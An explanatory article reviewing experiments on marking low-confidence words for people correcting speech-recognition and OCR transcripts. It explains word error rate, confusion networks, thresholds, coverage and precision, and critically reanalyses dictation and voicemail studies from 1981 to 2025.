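# Marking low-confidence words for people who correct speech-recognition and OCR transcripts

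## How recognisers score their own words and how marking is tested

Speech recognition turns speech into text, and optical character recognition (OCR) turns images of printed pages into text. Both make mistakes, so where accuracy matters a person reads the output and corrects it. Many recognisers give each word or character a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely that word or character is to be right. Confidence marking uses these scores to set doubtful words apart with shading, underlining, colour or highlighting. It is meant to help correctors look at the doubtful words first, and so work faster or miss fewer errors.

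Since the early 1980s, designers have built displays that mark low-confidence words, and researchers have tested them on dictation, voicemail, scanned pages and lecture recordings, with mixed results. These results matter again now because many people check text written by language models, and marking the doubtful passages is an obvious way to help them. Understanding the experiments requires a few terms, mostly from speech recognition.

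### Errors and the word error rate

A speech recogniser can make three kinds of error. It can replace one word with another (a substitution), add a word that nobody said (an insertion) or drop a word (a deletion). In *Efficient Correction Interfaces for Speech Recognition*, Vertanen (2009) used simulated errors to study how people's speech changes when a machine misrecognises them, and two of the examples together cover all three kinds. The original sentence was "when we moved in there was barely a tree around". One faulty version contained "there was bear lee a tree", which substitutes "bear" for "barely" and inserts "lee". Another contained "there was pear tree", which substitutes "pear" for "barely" and deletes "a".

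Word error rate (WER), the most common measure of a recogniser's accuracy, adds up the errors and divides by the number of words actually spoken:

WER = (substitutions + insertions + deletions) / words spoken

The sentence has ten words. The first version contains one substitution and one insertion, and the second contains one substitution and one deletion, so each has a WER of 2/10, or 20%. The rate can go above 100% because the errors are divided by the number of words spoken, not the number printed. If someone dictates only "barely" and the recogniser prints "bear lee", the WER is 200%.

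WER counts every error equally, but some errors matter more to readers than others. *Speech recognition confidence level display*, a US patent filed in 1997, gives the example of "there are no signs of cancer" being transcribed as "there are signs of cancer". Omitting one of the six words gives a WER of 17%, the same as printing "sign" instead of "signs".

The faulty sentence about cancer is also good English. *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition* (Vertanen and Kristensson, 2008) points out that a speech recogniser's errors are all valid words, because it chooses from a list of words it already has. A spelling checker therefore passes them all. Typical errors are "were" for "where", or a small word such as "a" or "to" added or left out. Missing words are probably the hardest to spot, since there is nothing on the screen to look at.

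OCR software works from the shapes of letters, and many of its errors are visibly misspelt. *OCR Post-Processing Error Correction Algorithm using Google Online Spelling Suggestion* (2012) gives the example of "How is your day" read as "Huw is your day". Nguyen, Jatowt and colleagues (2021), in *Survey of Post-OCR Processing Approaches*, call this a non-word error, because "Huw" is not in the dictionary; a wrong word that is in the dictionary is a real-word error. How many errors fall into each group depends partly on the dictionary. Early work reviewed in *Estimating Post-OCR Denoising Complexity on Numerical Texts* (2023) found that the share of real-word errors rose to 13% with a list of 100,000 words and to 15% with 350,000, because a longer list contains more words that an error can match by chance. With a shorter list, more correct but rare words look like mistakes. Other counts, made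 on OCR output, put real-word errors at more than half. Errors in numbers are especially hard to detect, because a misread digit usually gives another plausible number.

Still, a person correcting OCR can often spot an error by its spelling, whereas in a speech transcript a confidence score may be the only warning on the screen.

### Where a confidence score comes from

A speech recogniser considers many possible sentences and gives each a probability, which combines how well the words fit the sound with how common that sequence of words is. The simplest approach is to print the most probable sentence. In *Finding consensus in speech recognition*, Mangu, Brill and Stolcke worked out how to give each word its own probability by adding up the probabilities of all the candidate sentences that contain it at that point.

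In their example, a speaker said "I'm doing fine". Of the recogniser's ten best guesses, "I do inside" had the highest probability as a whole sentence, 0.16, but got every word wrong. Three of the guesses ended in "fine", with probabilities of 0.13, 0.11 and 0.04, so "fine" scores their sum, 0.28, more than any other word in the last position. In the same way, "doing" scores 0.49 from seven guesses, and "by" scores 0.45 in the first position. Choosing the highest-scoring word in each position gives "by doing fine", which has one error instead of three.

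The example also shows how such scores can mislead. The wrong word, "by", scores 0.45, and the correct word "fine" scores only 0.28. A display that marked every word below 0.4 would flag "fine" and leave "by" unmarked.

In practice the method runs on a word lattice, a graph that holds vastly more sentences than ten. An algorithm groups words that compete for the same stretch of sound, and puts the groups in order. The outcome is a word confusion network. Vertanen's thesis contains a small one, for which the best result is "the cat sat":

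| Position | Candidates and their probabilities | What the user sees | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the 0.8, a 0.2 | the | 0.8 |
| 2 | cat 0.6, fat 0.3, bat 0.1 | cat | 0.6 |
| 3 | no word 0.6, is 0.4 | nothing | 0.6 |
| 4 | sat 1.0 | sat | 1.0 |

The third row shows how a missing word can get a score. Some paths through the lattice have "is" between "cat" and "sat", and others go straight from "cat" to "sat". The network adds up the probabilities of the direct paths and assigns the total to an empty word. Here the empty word has the highest score, so the user sees "cat sat". But that score is only 0.6, which suggests that a word may be missing, and a display can put a visible gap there.

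A method that scores only the printed words cannot record this doubt. In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) compared nine current recognisers, most of which compute their scores with newer neural methods that tend to overstate confidence. They had to leave 7,489 missing words out of the analysis because those words had no score.

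The 1.0 for "sat" needs caution too, because it means only that no other candidate survived in the network, and the word could still be wrong. Mangu and colleagues warn that these probabilities tend to be too high, since the lattice holds only some of the sentences a person might have said. In their recordings of telephone conversations, a candidate with no rivals was correct 97% of the time. The other 3% are errors that a display based on these scores would leave unmarked.

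### Thresholds, coverage and precision

Designers normally pick a threshold, the confidence score below which a word gets a mark. With a threshold of 0.7, "the cat sat" would have marks on "cat" and on the gap after it. With a threshold of 0.9, "the" would be marked too. Graded shading also has a threshold in practice, because the shading becomes too faint to notice above some score. In Vertanen's display, the red underlining grew paler as the score rose and was almost invisible above 0.9, so the analysis used 0.9 as the threshold.

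Suppose a 100-word transcript contains 10 errors, all substitutions. The display marks 12 words, and 6 of these are errors.

| | Wrong words | Right words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Not marked | 4 | 84 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Coverage, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of all errors that are marked, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. Precision is the share of marks that fall on errors, here 6 out of 12, or 50%. The 6 marked words that are correct are false alarms, and the corrector spends a moment checking each one needlessly. The 4 unmarked errors are more worrying, because they look exactly like the 84 unmarked words that are correct.

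These figures are invented but realistic. When Kuhn and colleagues chose the best-balanced threshold for each transcript, average coverage ranged from 36% to 64% across the nine recognisers, and precision from 41% to 55%.

Moving the threshold improves one number and worsens the other. If the designer raises it until 25 words are marked, perhaps 8 of the 10 errors will be among them. Coverage is then 80%, but precision falls to 32%, and the corrector has to check 17 false alarms. If the designer lowers it until only 4 words are marked, 3 of them errors, precision is 75% and coverage is 30%.

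Half the marks in the table are false alarms, even though the display flags only 6 of the 90 correct words (about 7%), because correct words far outnumber errors. This gets worse as recognisers improve. If a transcript has 2 errors in 100 words and the scores separate right from wrong exactly as well as before, the display will mark, on average, slightly more than one of the two errors, along with 6 or 7 correct words. Only about one mark in six will then fall on an error. Better recognition therefore does not make marking more useful unless the scores improve too.

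The basic measure of how marks affect a corrector's work is the detection rate, the share of errors the person finds. Researchers compare it with a baseline, the same task without marks. Suppose a corrector finds 8 of 10 errors in the baseline. With marks, the same person finds all 6 marked errors but only 2 of the 4 unmarked ones. The detection rate is 80% both times, so an experimenter who looked only at the total would report that the marks had no effect, when in fact they helped the corrector find marked errors and made unmarked ones easier to miss. Studies that count marked and unmarked errors separately are therefore more useful.

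### Finding an error and fixing it

Correction has two steps, finding the errors and then fixing them. *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024) divides the task this way for speech, as Nguyen and colleagues do for OCR. Confidence marking can help directly only with finding errors, but the early dictation experiments timed both steps together.

If a paragraph takes 10 seconds to check and 40 seconds to repair, and marks cut the checking to 8 seconds, checking time falls by 20% but total time falls by only 4%, from 50 seconds to 48. Repair times might easily differ by 10 seconds from one paragraph to the next, because some people type faster than others and some errors take several attempts to fix. With a dozen or so volunteers, that variation would very likely hide the 2-second saving.

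Repair time can't be cleanly subtracted afterwards because, as Vertanen and Kristensson point out, someone retyping one word may notice another mistake nearby, and the same seconds then belong to both finding and fixing. They therefore removed fixing from their experiment. Participants read a short text aloud, then clicked on the errors in the recogniser's transcript. The software immediately replaced each one with the correct word from the original text. It used the original only for these replacements, and the marks came from the recogniser's own scores, mistakes included.

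This measures the finding of errors much more precisely, though finding arguably matters less. A firm that pays for corrected transcripts cares about the 48 seconds. If most of the work is fixing errors, a real gain in finding them may not justify building the display, unless it also reduces the number of errors that get through.

Some experimenters make participants continue until the text is perfect. Everyone then has a detection rate of 100%, so marks can show an effect only in the time taken. Others let participants stop when they are satisfied. This is closer to ordinary proofreading, but it lets people work faster by taking less care, so times mean little without detection rates. People also get quicker with practice during a session. Vertanen and Kristensson, like Kuhn and colleagues, had each person work both with and without marks, and varied the order.

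### From bright keywords to coloured doubts

The earliest confidence display that Vertanen knew of emphasised the words its recogniser was more sure of, whereas most later ones emphasise the doubtful words. Schmandt (1981), in *The Intelligent Ear*, described a digital dictaphone at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that drew recorded speech as a waveform on a touch-sensitive screen. Its recogniser could handle at most 120 chosen words, and searching a conversation for them took up to twelve times as long as the conversation. Each keyword it found appeared beneath the matching stretch of sound, in bright text if the recogniser's confidence was high and in faint grey if it was low.

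Schmandt made the doubtful keywords faint so that people could easily ignore them. The bright ones helped people editing a recording find places in it. Users could also confirm a keyword with a "verify" button, which turned it fully white, or remove it with an "erase" button.

Schmandt already faced the problem of choosing a threshold, because accepting lower confidence brought in more real keywords but also more false ones. At a rate of one false guess a minute, the system found between 25% and 75% of the keywords. Running the recording through the recogniser three times and taking a majority vote raised this to between 40% and 100%. These figures measure only the recogniser's performance, and Schmandt did not test whether the varying brightness helped anybody.

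A corrector instead needs the emphasis on the words most likely to be wrong. In a 1993 book chapter, Rhyne and Wolf suggested that an interface might highlight a result when the leading candidates were close and a substitution was likely. *Speech recognition confidence level display*, a 1997 patent, quotes them and objects that such a highlight is either on or off. It proposes several levels of doubt, each with its own colour, shade or font, while words above the confidence threshold stay in ordinary type. The user sets the threshold and the number of levels. That seems sensible, since someone checking a medical report may put up with false alarms that would annoy someone dictating a quick note. The patent also allows the reverse, with colour on the words above the threshold, which is similar to Schmandt's arrangement.

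The paper reports no trial with users, and its method does not really handle its own best example, in which "there are no signs of cancer" is transcribed as "there are signs of cancer". The recogniser scores only the words it outputs, so the missing "no" gets no score. Unless the neighbouring words happened to score badly, the whole sentence would appear in ordinary type.

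## Highlighted errors in a dictation system: Suhm, Myers and Waibel, 2001

Around the time of that patent, Bernhard Suhm, a doctoral student at Karlsruhe and Carnegie Mellon universities, built a dictation system that highlighted doubtful words, and he timed people using it. *Multimodal Interactive Error Recovery for Non-Conversational Speech User Interfaces* (Suhm, 1998) is the first full account. Suhm, Myers and Waibel reanalysed the results in *Multimodal error correction for speech user interfaces* (2001).

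Suhm, Myers and Waibel mainly wanted to know whether people would correct errors faster by switching to another kind of input, such as handwriting, because a recogniser that gets a word wrong will often get it wrong again when the speaker repeats it. Highlighting was a side question, so the experiment measured how people fixed errors at least as much as how they found them.

### The system and the task

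The user dictated a sentence into a headset microphone, and the transcript appeared on a touchscreen. The user tapped a wrong word to select it, and could then say the word again, spell it aloud, write it on the screen with a pen or pick a replacement from a list of alternatives. The user could also delete words and move the cursor with pen strokes.

One version of the system also showed words in red as likely errors if their confidence score, calculated from the recogniser's word lattice, was below 0.6. Only this version had a "Select Next Error" button, which jumped to the next run of red words. The button saved a tap when the red words were wrong, but it skipped any unmarked errors in between.

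Fifteen students and administrative staff took part, most of them new to speech recognition. After 45 to 60 minutes of training, they read newspaper sentences aloud, about 19 words at a time, and corrected the transcripts. They were told to correct every error as quickly as possible.

The recogniser got about 75% of the words right, so a typical sentence had almost five errors. Commercial dictation systems of the time reached 90%, but they first adapted to the speaker's voice, a step Suhm skipped to keep the sessions short.

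Each participant worked under four conditions, in varying order. All four offered the list of alternatives.

| Correction method | Corrected words per minute | Seconds per corrected word |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard and mouse | 6.6 | 9.1 |
| Speech and pen | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| Speech and pen, with highlighting | 4.1 | 14.6 |
| Saying the words again | 2.7 | 22.2 |

The dissertation describes the sessions slightly differently, with three conditions for the fifteen participants and an earlier pilot in which six people tried correcting by repetition alone. In both accounts, all fifteen used speech and pen with and without highlighting, the comparison that matters here.

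### Slower, but possibly by chance

With highlighting, people took about 2 seconds (17%) longer to correct each word. Suhm and Myers write that highlighting of this quality "hurts overall performance", but their statistical test does not establish this.

Four conditions make six possible pairs, and comparing more pairs makes it more likely that at least one will differ by luck. The researchers used Tukey's "honestly significant difference" test, which allows for this by setting a minimum gap that two averages must exceed, in this case 1.2 words a minute. Keyboard correction beat speech and pen by 1.8, so that difference counts as real. The gap between highlighting and no highlighting was only 0.7, which is below the minimum.

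Highlighting may still have made a difference. Adding and subtracting 1.2 gives a rough range for the true effect, from 1.9 words a minute slower to 0.5 faster. Highlighting could therefore have raised the time per word from 12.5 seconds to about 21, or cut it to about 11, which would be a worthwhile gain. People were slower on average with highlighting, but fifteen people were too few to show whether it slows people down or speeds them up.

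In an earlier dissertation, Suhm reported a smaller difference, 4.0 words a minute with highlighting and 4.5 without, but called it significant. The later analysis is safer to rely on, because the dissertation does not name the test and the 4.5 includes data from pilot participants, who never used the highlighting.

### How much time was there to save?

Suhm also timed the separate parts of a correction, and the times show that highlighting could have sped up little of the work. With handwriting, the method people chose most often, it took about 3.5 seconds to find and select the word, decide how to fix it and move the hand into place. Writing the word and waiting for the software to read it took another 4.9 seconds. Each attempt therefore took 8.4 seconds, and since only 75% of attempts worked, the average correction took 8.4 / 0.75, or about 11 seconds.

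Highlighting could reduce only the first 3.5 seconds, and only the part of them that went on finding and selecting the word.

The choice of correction method mattered far more. By the same calculation, a correction made by saying the word again took about 24 seconds, because only 35% of attempts worked. Participants still kept trying this method, usually before any other. If they had used it instead of handwriting for one more correction in six, their average time would have risen by about 2 seconds, enough to explain the whole apparent slowdown. Suhm, Myers and Waibel combined the sessions with and without highlighting when they counted how often people used each method, so we can't tell from their figures whether this happened.

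The instructions further limited how much time highlighting could save. Participants were warned that the system would miss some errors and highlight some correct words, and were told to double-check everything. This was sound advice, but it ruled out the most obvious way to save time, which is to skip the unmarked words. According to Suhm, participants did read the whole text because they could not trust the highlighting, and the wrong highlights confused them.

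Errors were probably easy to find even without highlighting, because the participants had just read the sentence aloud from a script and one word in four was wrong.

### What 89% tagging accuracy means

Suhm, Myers and Waibel blame the result on unreliable confidence scores. Their software classified 89% of words correctly, by marking wrong words or leaving right words unmarked. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because when 75% of the words are right, a display with no marks classifies 75% of them correctly.

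Even that comparison overstates how much the confidence scores helped. Suhm measured the 89% on dictated sentences in which the recogniser got about 83% of the words right. A display with no marks would therefore have scored about 83%, so the confidence scores added about 6 percentage points.

If the 89% accuracy held in the experiment, the software misclassified 11% of the words, or about 2.1 in a sentence of 19.4 words. (The dissertation also gives a figure of 87%, which would make it 2.5.) If the mistakes were spread at random, only about one sentence in ten would have had every word classified correctly. Participants would have seen highlighting errors within the first sentence or two, which makes the distrust Suhm describes understandable.

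The 89% also doesn't distinguish unmarked errors from false alarms. Neither account gives the number of each, which makes a great difference to the person correcting. The table shows three possible breakdowns for 100 words with 25 errors and 11 misclassified words.

| How the 11 mistakes divide | Marked errors | Unmarked errors | False alarms | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All are unmarked errors | 14 | 11 | 0 | 56% | 100% |
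| Half and half | 19.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 78% | 78% |
| All are false alarms | 25 | 0 | 11 | 100% | 69% |

In the first case, every marked word needs correcting, but nearly half the errors are unmarked. In the last, the corrector could safely ignore every unmarked word. Experiments with these two displays might well produce different results, even though both have a tagging accuracy of 89%.

Suhm concluded that tagging accuracy would have to exceed 90% for highlighting to save time. The experiment tested only one level of accuracy, so it cannot show the level at which highlighting would start to save time. 90% is also a poor target, because a display with no marks would score 95% on a transcript with 5 errors in 100 words.

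A comparison with perfect highlighting would have been more informative, because it would have shown the most that any confidence score could achieve. Suhm planned one, using the known text to mark exactly the misrecognised words, but the published results cover only imperfect highlighting. Suhm and Myers expected perfect highlighting to speed up correction and left to future research whether confidence scores could become good enough. Kuhn and colleagues still found no gain in efficiency with recognisers of the 2020s.

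### Choosing the threshold

Suhm chose the threshold of 0.6 because it gave the fewest mistakes in total, counting an unmarked error and a false alarm as equally bad. There is good reason to doubt that they are equally bad, and Suhm says in a footnote in the dissertation that this assumption needed further research.

Suppose that failing to mark an error costs the corrector M seconds, and that a false alarm costs F seconds. If a word has probability p of being right, leaving it unmarked costs (1 − p) × M on average, and marking it costs p × F. Marking is therefore worthwhile when

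p < M / (M + F)

If an unmarked error and a false alarm are equally harmful, the display should mark every word that is more likely wrong than right, so the cut-off is 0.5. The best cut-off was actually 0.6, which suggests the scores ran slightly too high, a tendency Mangu and colleagues also warned of. If an unmarked error is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the cut-off rises to 10/11, or about 0.91, and the display should mark far more words.

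The best confidence threshold for marking words depends on how the person reads. Someone who looks only at the marked words will leave every unmarked error in the text, and so needs a high threshold, which marks more words. Someone who reads every word will find most of the unmarked errors anyway, so a missing mark does little harm, while each false alarm still wastes a moment. That reader is better off with a few marks that are nearly always right.

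Suhm's participants were told to read every word, so a threshold below 0.6 might have suited them better. They couldn't change the threshold, whereas users could set it themselves in the design described in *Speech recognition confidence level display*.

### Errors left in the text

In the dissertation, text that people corrected by speech and pen was 99% accurate. Suhm gives no separate accuracy figures for sessions with and without highlighting, or for marked and unmarked errors. The red words may have drawn attention away from unmarked errors, or the extra 2 seconds per word may have made the text more accurate.

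Breaking down the remaining errors might not have answered the question. The highlighted sessions began with 739 errors in roughly 3,400 words. If 1% of the words were still wrong at the end, about 34 errors remained, or two or three per participant, which is very few for a comparison.

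## Moving the cursor to suspect words: Endo, Ward and Terada, 2002

Endo, Ward and Terada, at the University of Tokyo, tried aids similar to Suhm's at about the same time, but in an ordinary text editor with a keyboard, whereas Suhm's participants used a touchscreen. In *Can confidence scores help users post-editing speech recognizer output?* (2002), they proposed an editor that highlights suspect words and has a command to move the cursor to the next one, much like Suhm's "Select Next Error" button. They concluded from "simple experiments" that both functions could be valuable, even with the recognisers of the day.

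Endo, Ward and Terada had already described the editor in a Japanese paper, *認識信頼度を用いた誤認識修正支援エディタの検討* (遠藤, ワード and 寺田, 2001), which included a mathematical model of correction time and three small trials. They wanted to know why dictation saved so little time. Typing a Japanese text of about 700 characters took between 6 and 8.5 minutes. Dictating it took 2 minutes, but correction brought the total to about 5, so more than half the time was spent on correction.

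### The model of correction time

The model assumes that people dictate the whole text first and correct it afterwards. Without marks, they read every word, move the cursor to each error and retype it. With marks, they read only the marked words and leave every unmarked error in the text. Let A be the marked errors, B the false alarms and C the unmarked errors, each as a share of all words. The average cost in seconds per word of text is then

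without marks: 0.8 + (1.0 + 4.0) × (A + C)

with marks: (0.8 + 0.2) × (A + B) + 4.0 × A + x × C

Judging whether a word is right takes 0.8 seconds, moving the cursor to an error takes 1.0 second, and deleting and retyping the word takes 4.0 seconds. The jump command cuts the cursor movement to 0.2 seconds. Endo and colleagues took these times from published research on text editing. The last term, x, is the penalty for an error left in the text, measured as the number of seconds the writer would willingly spend to get rid of it.

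The rows below use the earlier example of a 100-word transcript with 10 errors, in which the display marks 6 of the errors and 6 correct words. The first two rows follow the model. The third adds the case of someone who has the marks and the jump command but still reads every word and fixes every error.

| Way of working | Reading | Moving the cursor | Retyping | Total | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
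| No marks | 80 s | 10 s | 40 s | 130 s | 0 |
| Marks, reading only marked words | 9.6 s | 2.4 s | 24 s | 36 s | 4 |
| Marks, reading everything | 80 s | 6.4 s | 40 s | 126.4 s | 0 |

Reading only the marked words saves 94 seconds. About 70 of those seconds come from not reading the other 88 words, and another 20 come from not fixing the 4 unmarked errors. The jump command saves less than 4 seconds. Someone who reads every word saves only that time, about 3%.

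Whether the 94 seconds are worth having depends on x. Subtracting one cost from the other shows that the marks pay when

B + (x − 5) × C < 0.8

In the example, this holds as long as x is below 23.5 seconds. In one of their trials, Endo and colleagues set x at 3 seconds for an email and 20 for an academic paper. Marks would lower the total for both, though only slightly for the paper (116 seconds with marks, 130 without). Someone might gladly spend a minute to remove an error from a medical report, and with x at 60 seconds the total with marks would be 276 seconds, more than twice the total without them.

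Retyping a word takes 4 seconds, so if an error left in an email counts as only 3, the writer should not fix even the marked errors. Leaving all 10 errors in would count as 30 seconds, less than the total for either way of correcting the transcript. People do correct their emails, so 3 seconds is probably too low.

The reading time, however, looks too high at 0.8 seconds a word, or 75 words a minute. Vertanen later found that people needed only about 0.25 seconds a word to check error-free English transcripts of sentences they had just dictated. Japanese words and unfamiliar text may well take longer. But at Vertanen's speed, skipping the 88 unmarked words, which is the editor's main attraction, would save 22 seconds instead of 70.

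### What the trials found

The best-known result is a 13% speed-up, compared with the 46% predicted by the model. Vertanen writes that the experiment used simulated errors at a word error rate of between 10% and 19%, that participants had to correct every error, and that Endo, Ward and Terada did not report whether the difference was statistically significant. In the 130-second example, working 13% faster would cut the time to 115 seconds, and working 46% faster would cut it to 89.

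The 13% matches a figure in the 2001 report, where ten people corrected texts of about 70 words. The experimenters put errors into the texts and chose at random which words to highlight, so they could control the numbers of marked errors, false alarms and unmarked errors. Each person corrected the same faulty text in three ways, with other texts in between to make the errors harder to remember. People worked 13% faster on average with highlighting than without it, but only 10% faster with both highlighting and the jump command.

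The jump command shortens the distance to each error, so it is surprising that it slowed anyone down. Endo and colleagues suggest that participants were not used to it. This is plausible, since using an unfamiliar key can easily take longer than the 0.8 seconds it is supposed to save, but chance is an equally plausible explanation. They write that results varied widely between people, and the quality of the highlighting explained little of the variation. They gave each display a reliability score, which fell with every false alarm and fell further with every unmarked error. The correlation between this score and the speed-up was 0.195 with highlighting alone and 0.488 with the jump command, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

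Another of their trials gives more reason to doubt the 13%. Five people corrected a text of about 120 words with and without perfect highlighting, which marked every error and nothing else. The editor had no jump command this time. Suhm had planned this kind of comparison but never published one.

| Participant | With perfect highlighting | Without highlighting | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 378 s | 386 s | 8 s |
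| 2 | 335 s | 377 s | 42 s |
| 3 | 371 s | 387 s | 16 s |
| 4 | 375 s | 411 s | 36 s |
| 5 | 324 s | 262 s | −62 s |

Endo and colleagues concluded that highlighting helps most people. Four of the five people were faster with it, but the fifth was so much slower that the average saving was only 8 seconds, or 2%. With so few people and such uneven differences, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 44 seconds slower to 60 seconds faster. It would be strange if flawed highlighting really made people 13% faster and perfect highlighting only 2%, so both trials were probably too small to measure the effect.

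### Why fixing every error changes the result

The 46% prediction and the 13% result probably reflect different ways of working. If the prediction came from the model in the 2001 report, it applies to people who skip the unmarked words. Participants who must correct every error can't skip those words, because some errors are in them. They have to read everything, as in the third row of the first table, so most of the predicted saving disappears.

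The rule also removes the main danger of marking, that unmarked errors stay in the text. At work, someone who checked only the highlighted words in the example would send out a document with 4 errors. In the experiment, that person has to go back and find them, so trusting the marks too much only slows them down. An employer therefore can't tell from a 13% speed-up under this rule how many errors would remain if correctors decided for themselves when to stop.

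Endo and colleagues did look at the errors left behind in a third trial. Ten people corrected only the highlighted words, then rated the resulting text from 1 to 5, once as an email and once as an academic paper. The researchers counted a rating of 3 ("neither") as favourable. The formula correctly predicted whether the rating would be favourable or unfavourable in 64 of 88 cases, or about 73%.

But 58 of the 88 ratings were favourable, so predicting a favourable rating every time would have been right 66% of the time. The formula did better at identifying bad cases. Of the 24 texts it rejected, participants rated 15 unfavourably and 9 as "neither". But they also disliked 15 of the 64 it accepted. One reason was that an error in a keyword could spoil a text with few errors, whereas the model, like WER, treats every error as equally serious.

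Endo, Ward and Terada also warn that too many highlights slow people down, which the model does not account for. They suspect the model might fail once the display marks more than 35% of the correct words.

Kemp (2004) was less hopeful about the jump command. In the patent application *Method processing recognized speech*, Kemp describes highlighted words with forward and back keys to move between them, and says this "did not substantially help" people correct text faster. Kemp gives no data, and inventors have a reason to belittle earlier designs. Kemp instead proposes marking only about 0.5% of the words at a time, or 5 in a 1,000-word document. Once the user has checked those words, it is certain which were right, and the software uses this to rescore the rest, especially words within about three places of a correction. It then marks the next few, and stops when it estimates that few enough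 errors remain. This might catch errors that a single round of marking would miss, but the application reports no trial with users.

### Moving the cursor by voice

With a keyboard or mouse, moving the cursor is a small part of the work, 10 seconds out of 130 in the example. Users can place the cursor quickly and accurately because they see it move as they steer it, according to the US patent *Method and apparatus for fast voice selection of error words in dictated text*. People who can't use their hands have to move it with spoken commands, which the recogniser can also mishear. In *Hands-free, speech-based navigation during dictation*, Sears, Feng and colleagues cite a study in which users spent 66% of their time on correction, and half of that time moving from one place in the text to another.

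Feng and Sears (2004), in *Using confidence scores to improve hands-free speech based navigation in continuous dictation systems*, therefore used confidence scores to decide where the cursor should stop. They placed navigation anchors, points that a user can jump between by voice, at likely errors. According to Vertanen, navigating with these anchors took slightly fewer commands in simulations than with evenly spaced anchors, which don't require confidence scores. Feng and Sears also ran a trial with users but did not compare the two kinds of anchor in it, so we can't tell from it whether the confidence scores saved users time.

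An invented example suggests why the simulated advantage was small. Suppose the cursor is at the start of a text and word 47 is wrong. With an anchor at every tenth word, the user jumps five times to reach word 50 and then steps back three words, which takes 8 commands. If the only confidence-based anchors are at words 12, 31 and 47, the user reaches the error in three jumps. But if word 47 got a high confidence score and therefore no anchor, the user has to jump twice and then step forward 16 words, which takes 18 commands. Evenly spaced anchors never match the best case, but one is always within 5 words of an error.

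Some of the same researchers soon looked for something better than the recogniser's own scores. In *Applying the Naïve Bayes classifier to assist users in detecting speech recognition errors*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues refer to "limited success" with raw confidence scores and use a statistical classifier to predict which words were wrong.

### Does marking save time only when errors are slow to reach?

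Simple arithmetic partly supports the idea that marking saves time only for people who are slow to reach an error. If a user spends a third of a session moving the cursor, and marks let them jump instantly to 60% of the errors, the session could be up to 20% shorter. For the keyboard user in the example, the same calculation gives less than 5%. False alarms would reduce both figures.

The experiments, however, don't establish either half of the claim. Nobody in these studies measured how much time confidence-based anchors saved hands-free users, and evenly spaced anchors might save most of that time. For keyboard users, the 13% speed-up in the 2001 report came from highlighting alone, which didn't move the cursor. If that gain was real, it must have come from users noticing errors sooner or reading the unmarked words less carefully.

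The word "only" is wrong in any case, because nearly all the benefit in the Tokyo model comes from reading less. Anyone checking a long text can benefit this way, however fast they move the cursor, but they will miss errors that aren't marked.

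## Shaded voicemail transcripts: Burke, Amento and Isenhour, 2006

Skipping words suits people who want only the gist. Someone with a dozen voicemail messages wants to know who called and why, and probably won't fix every transcript error to find out. In *Error correction of voicemail transcripts in SCANMail*, Burke, Amento and Isenhour (2006) studied how people corrected voicemail transcripts with the doubtful words shaded. They write in the abstract that shading may be more helpful than earlier work had reported. Later researchers disagree about whether the study tested whether shading helps.

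### How people used SCANMail

SCANMail, a research system from the American telephone company AT&T, displayed voicemail in a window much like an email program's. A speech recogniser transcribed each message. Users could search or skim the text, or select a passage to hear the matching part of the recording.

Whittaker, Hirschberg and colleagues reported in *SCANMail* (2002) that the recogniser got 76% of words right, about the same as in Suhm's experiment. But Suhm's participants had just read each sentence aloud, so they knew the correct words. Someone reading a voicemail transcript has to guess a doubtful word from the context or play the recording, so playback is a large part of the work of checking.

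Eighteen people used SCANMail at work for eight weeks. The transcripts reduced how much they listened to, even though a quarter of the words were wrong. When people opened a transcript, they did not play the message 24% of the time. When they did play a message, they skipped part of it about half the time.

The transcripts also misled people. In a laboratory test with eight users, those who scrolled a lot tended to do worse, and Whittaker and colleagues took this scrolling as a sign of struggling with a poor transcript. Some users forgot that a search would miss a message if the recogniser had got the keyword wrong. Whittaker and colleagues suggested greying out low-confidence words so that readers would treat them with caution, and letting people edit the transcripts, as several users had asked. Burke, Amento and Isenhour took up both ideas in their 2006 study.

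### A menu or plain typing

Burke, Amento and Isenhour compared an editor that offered a menu of alternatives for a word with one in which people typed the replacement. People who had the menu spent less time playing audio and concentrated on the important words.

Two of the three researchers had described editors of this kind in a patent application filed in March 2006, *Error Correction In Automatic Speech Recognition Transcripts* (Amento, Isenhour and Stead, 2007). Their design shows words with a confidence score below 0.93 in grey and the rest in black. By the formula given earlier, a threshold of 0.93 is right if an unmarked error does about 13 times as much harm as a false alarm. The ratio would be lower if the scores were too high.

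The user opens the menu by resting the pointer on a grey word for about four seconds or by right-clicking it. The menu lists perhaps ten other candidates from the confusion network, most probable first, and also lets the user delete the word or type a different one. The menu probably explains the shorter playback times in the experiment, because someone who sees the right word in a list may recognise it without listening again.

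The application includes an example message from a fitness centre. The grey words and what the caller actually said line up roughly like this:

| Caller's words | Grey words in the transcript |
|---|---|
| fitness room | less in this room |
| we're closed | i'm a close |
| the pool | paul |
| Sixth | six |
| located at the corner | looking at it's a quarter |
| the park | party |

A menu of single words works well for "paul" and "party", but for "looking at it's a quarter" most people would rather retype the phrase. Of the 15 grey words, 13 are wrong, a precision of 87%, and the two false alarms are "room" and "at". However, inventors choose examples that make their designs look good, and none of the recent recognisers that Kuhn and colleagues tested came close to this precision on average.

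Concentrating on important words makes sense when correcting voicemail transcripts. Someone who wants to swim on Saturday needs "paul" corrected to "pool", but almost anyone could still find the building if "six" were left in place of "Sixth". Word error rate (WER) would understate the value of this selective editing, and experiments that require people to fix every error don't allow it.

The menu may also have influenced which words people fixed. In the patent application, it opens on grey words, whereas the typing tool works on any phrase. If the experiment used the same design, the menu would have steered people towards shaded words, making its effect hard to separate from that of the shading.

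### Did the study test shading?

Vertanen and Kristensson write that Burke and colleagues never treated shading as an independent variable, meaning that they did not compare correction with and without it. Kuhn and colleagues, however, cite the study as evidence that highlighting low-confidence words could slightly improve correction accuracy without changing editing speed. If they mean an improvement over unshaded transcripts, the two accounts contradict each other.

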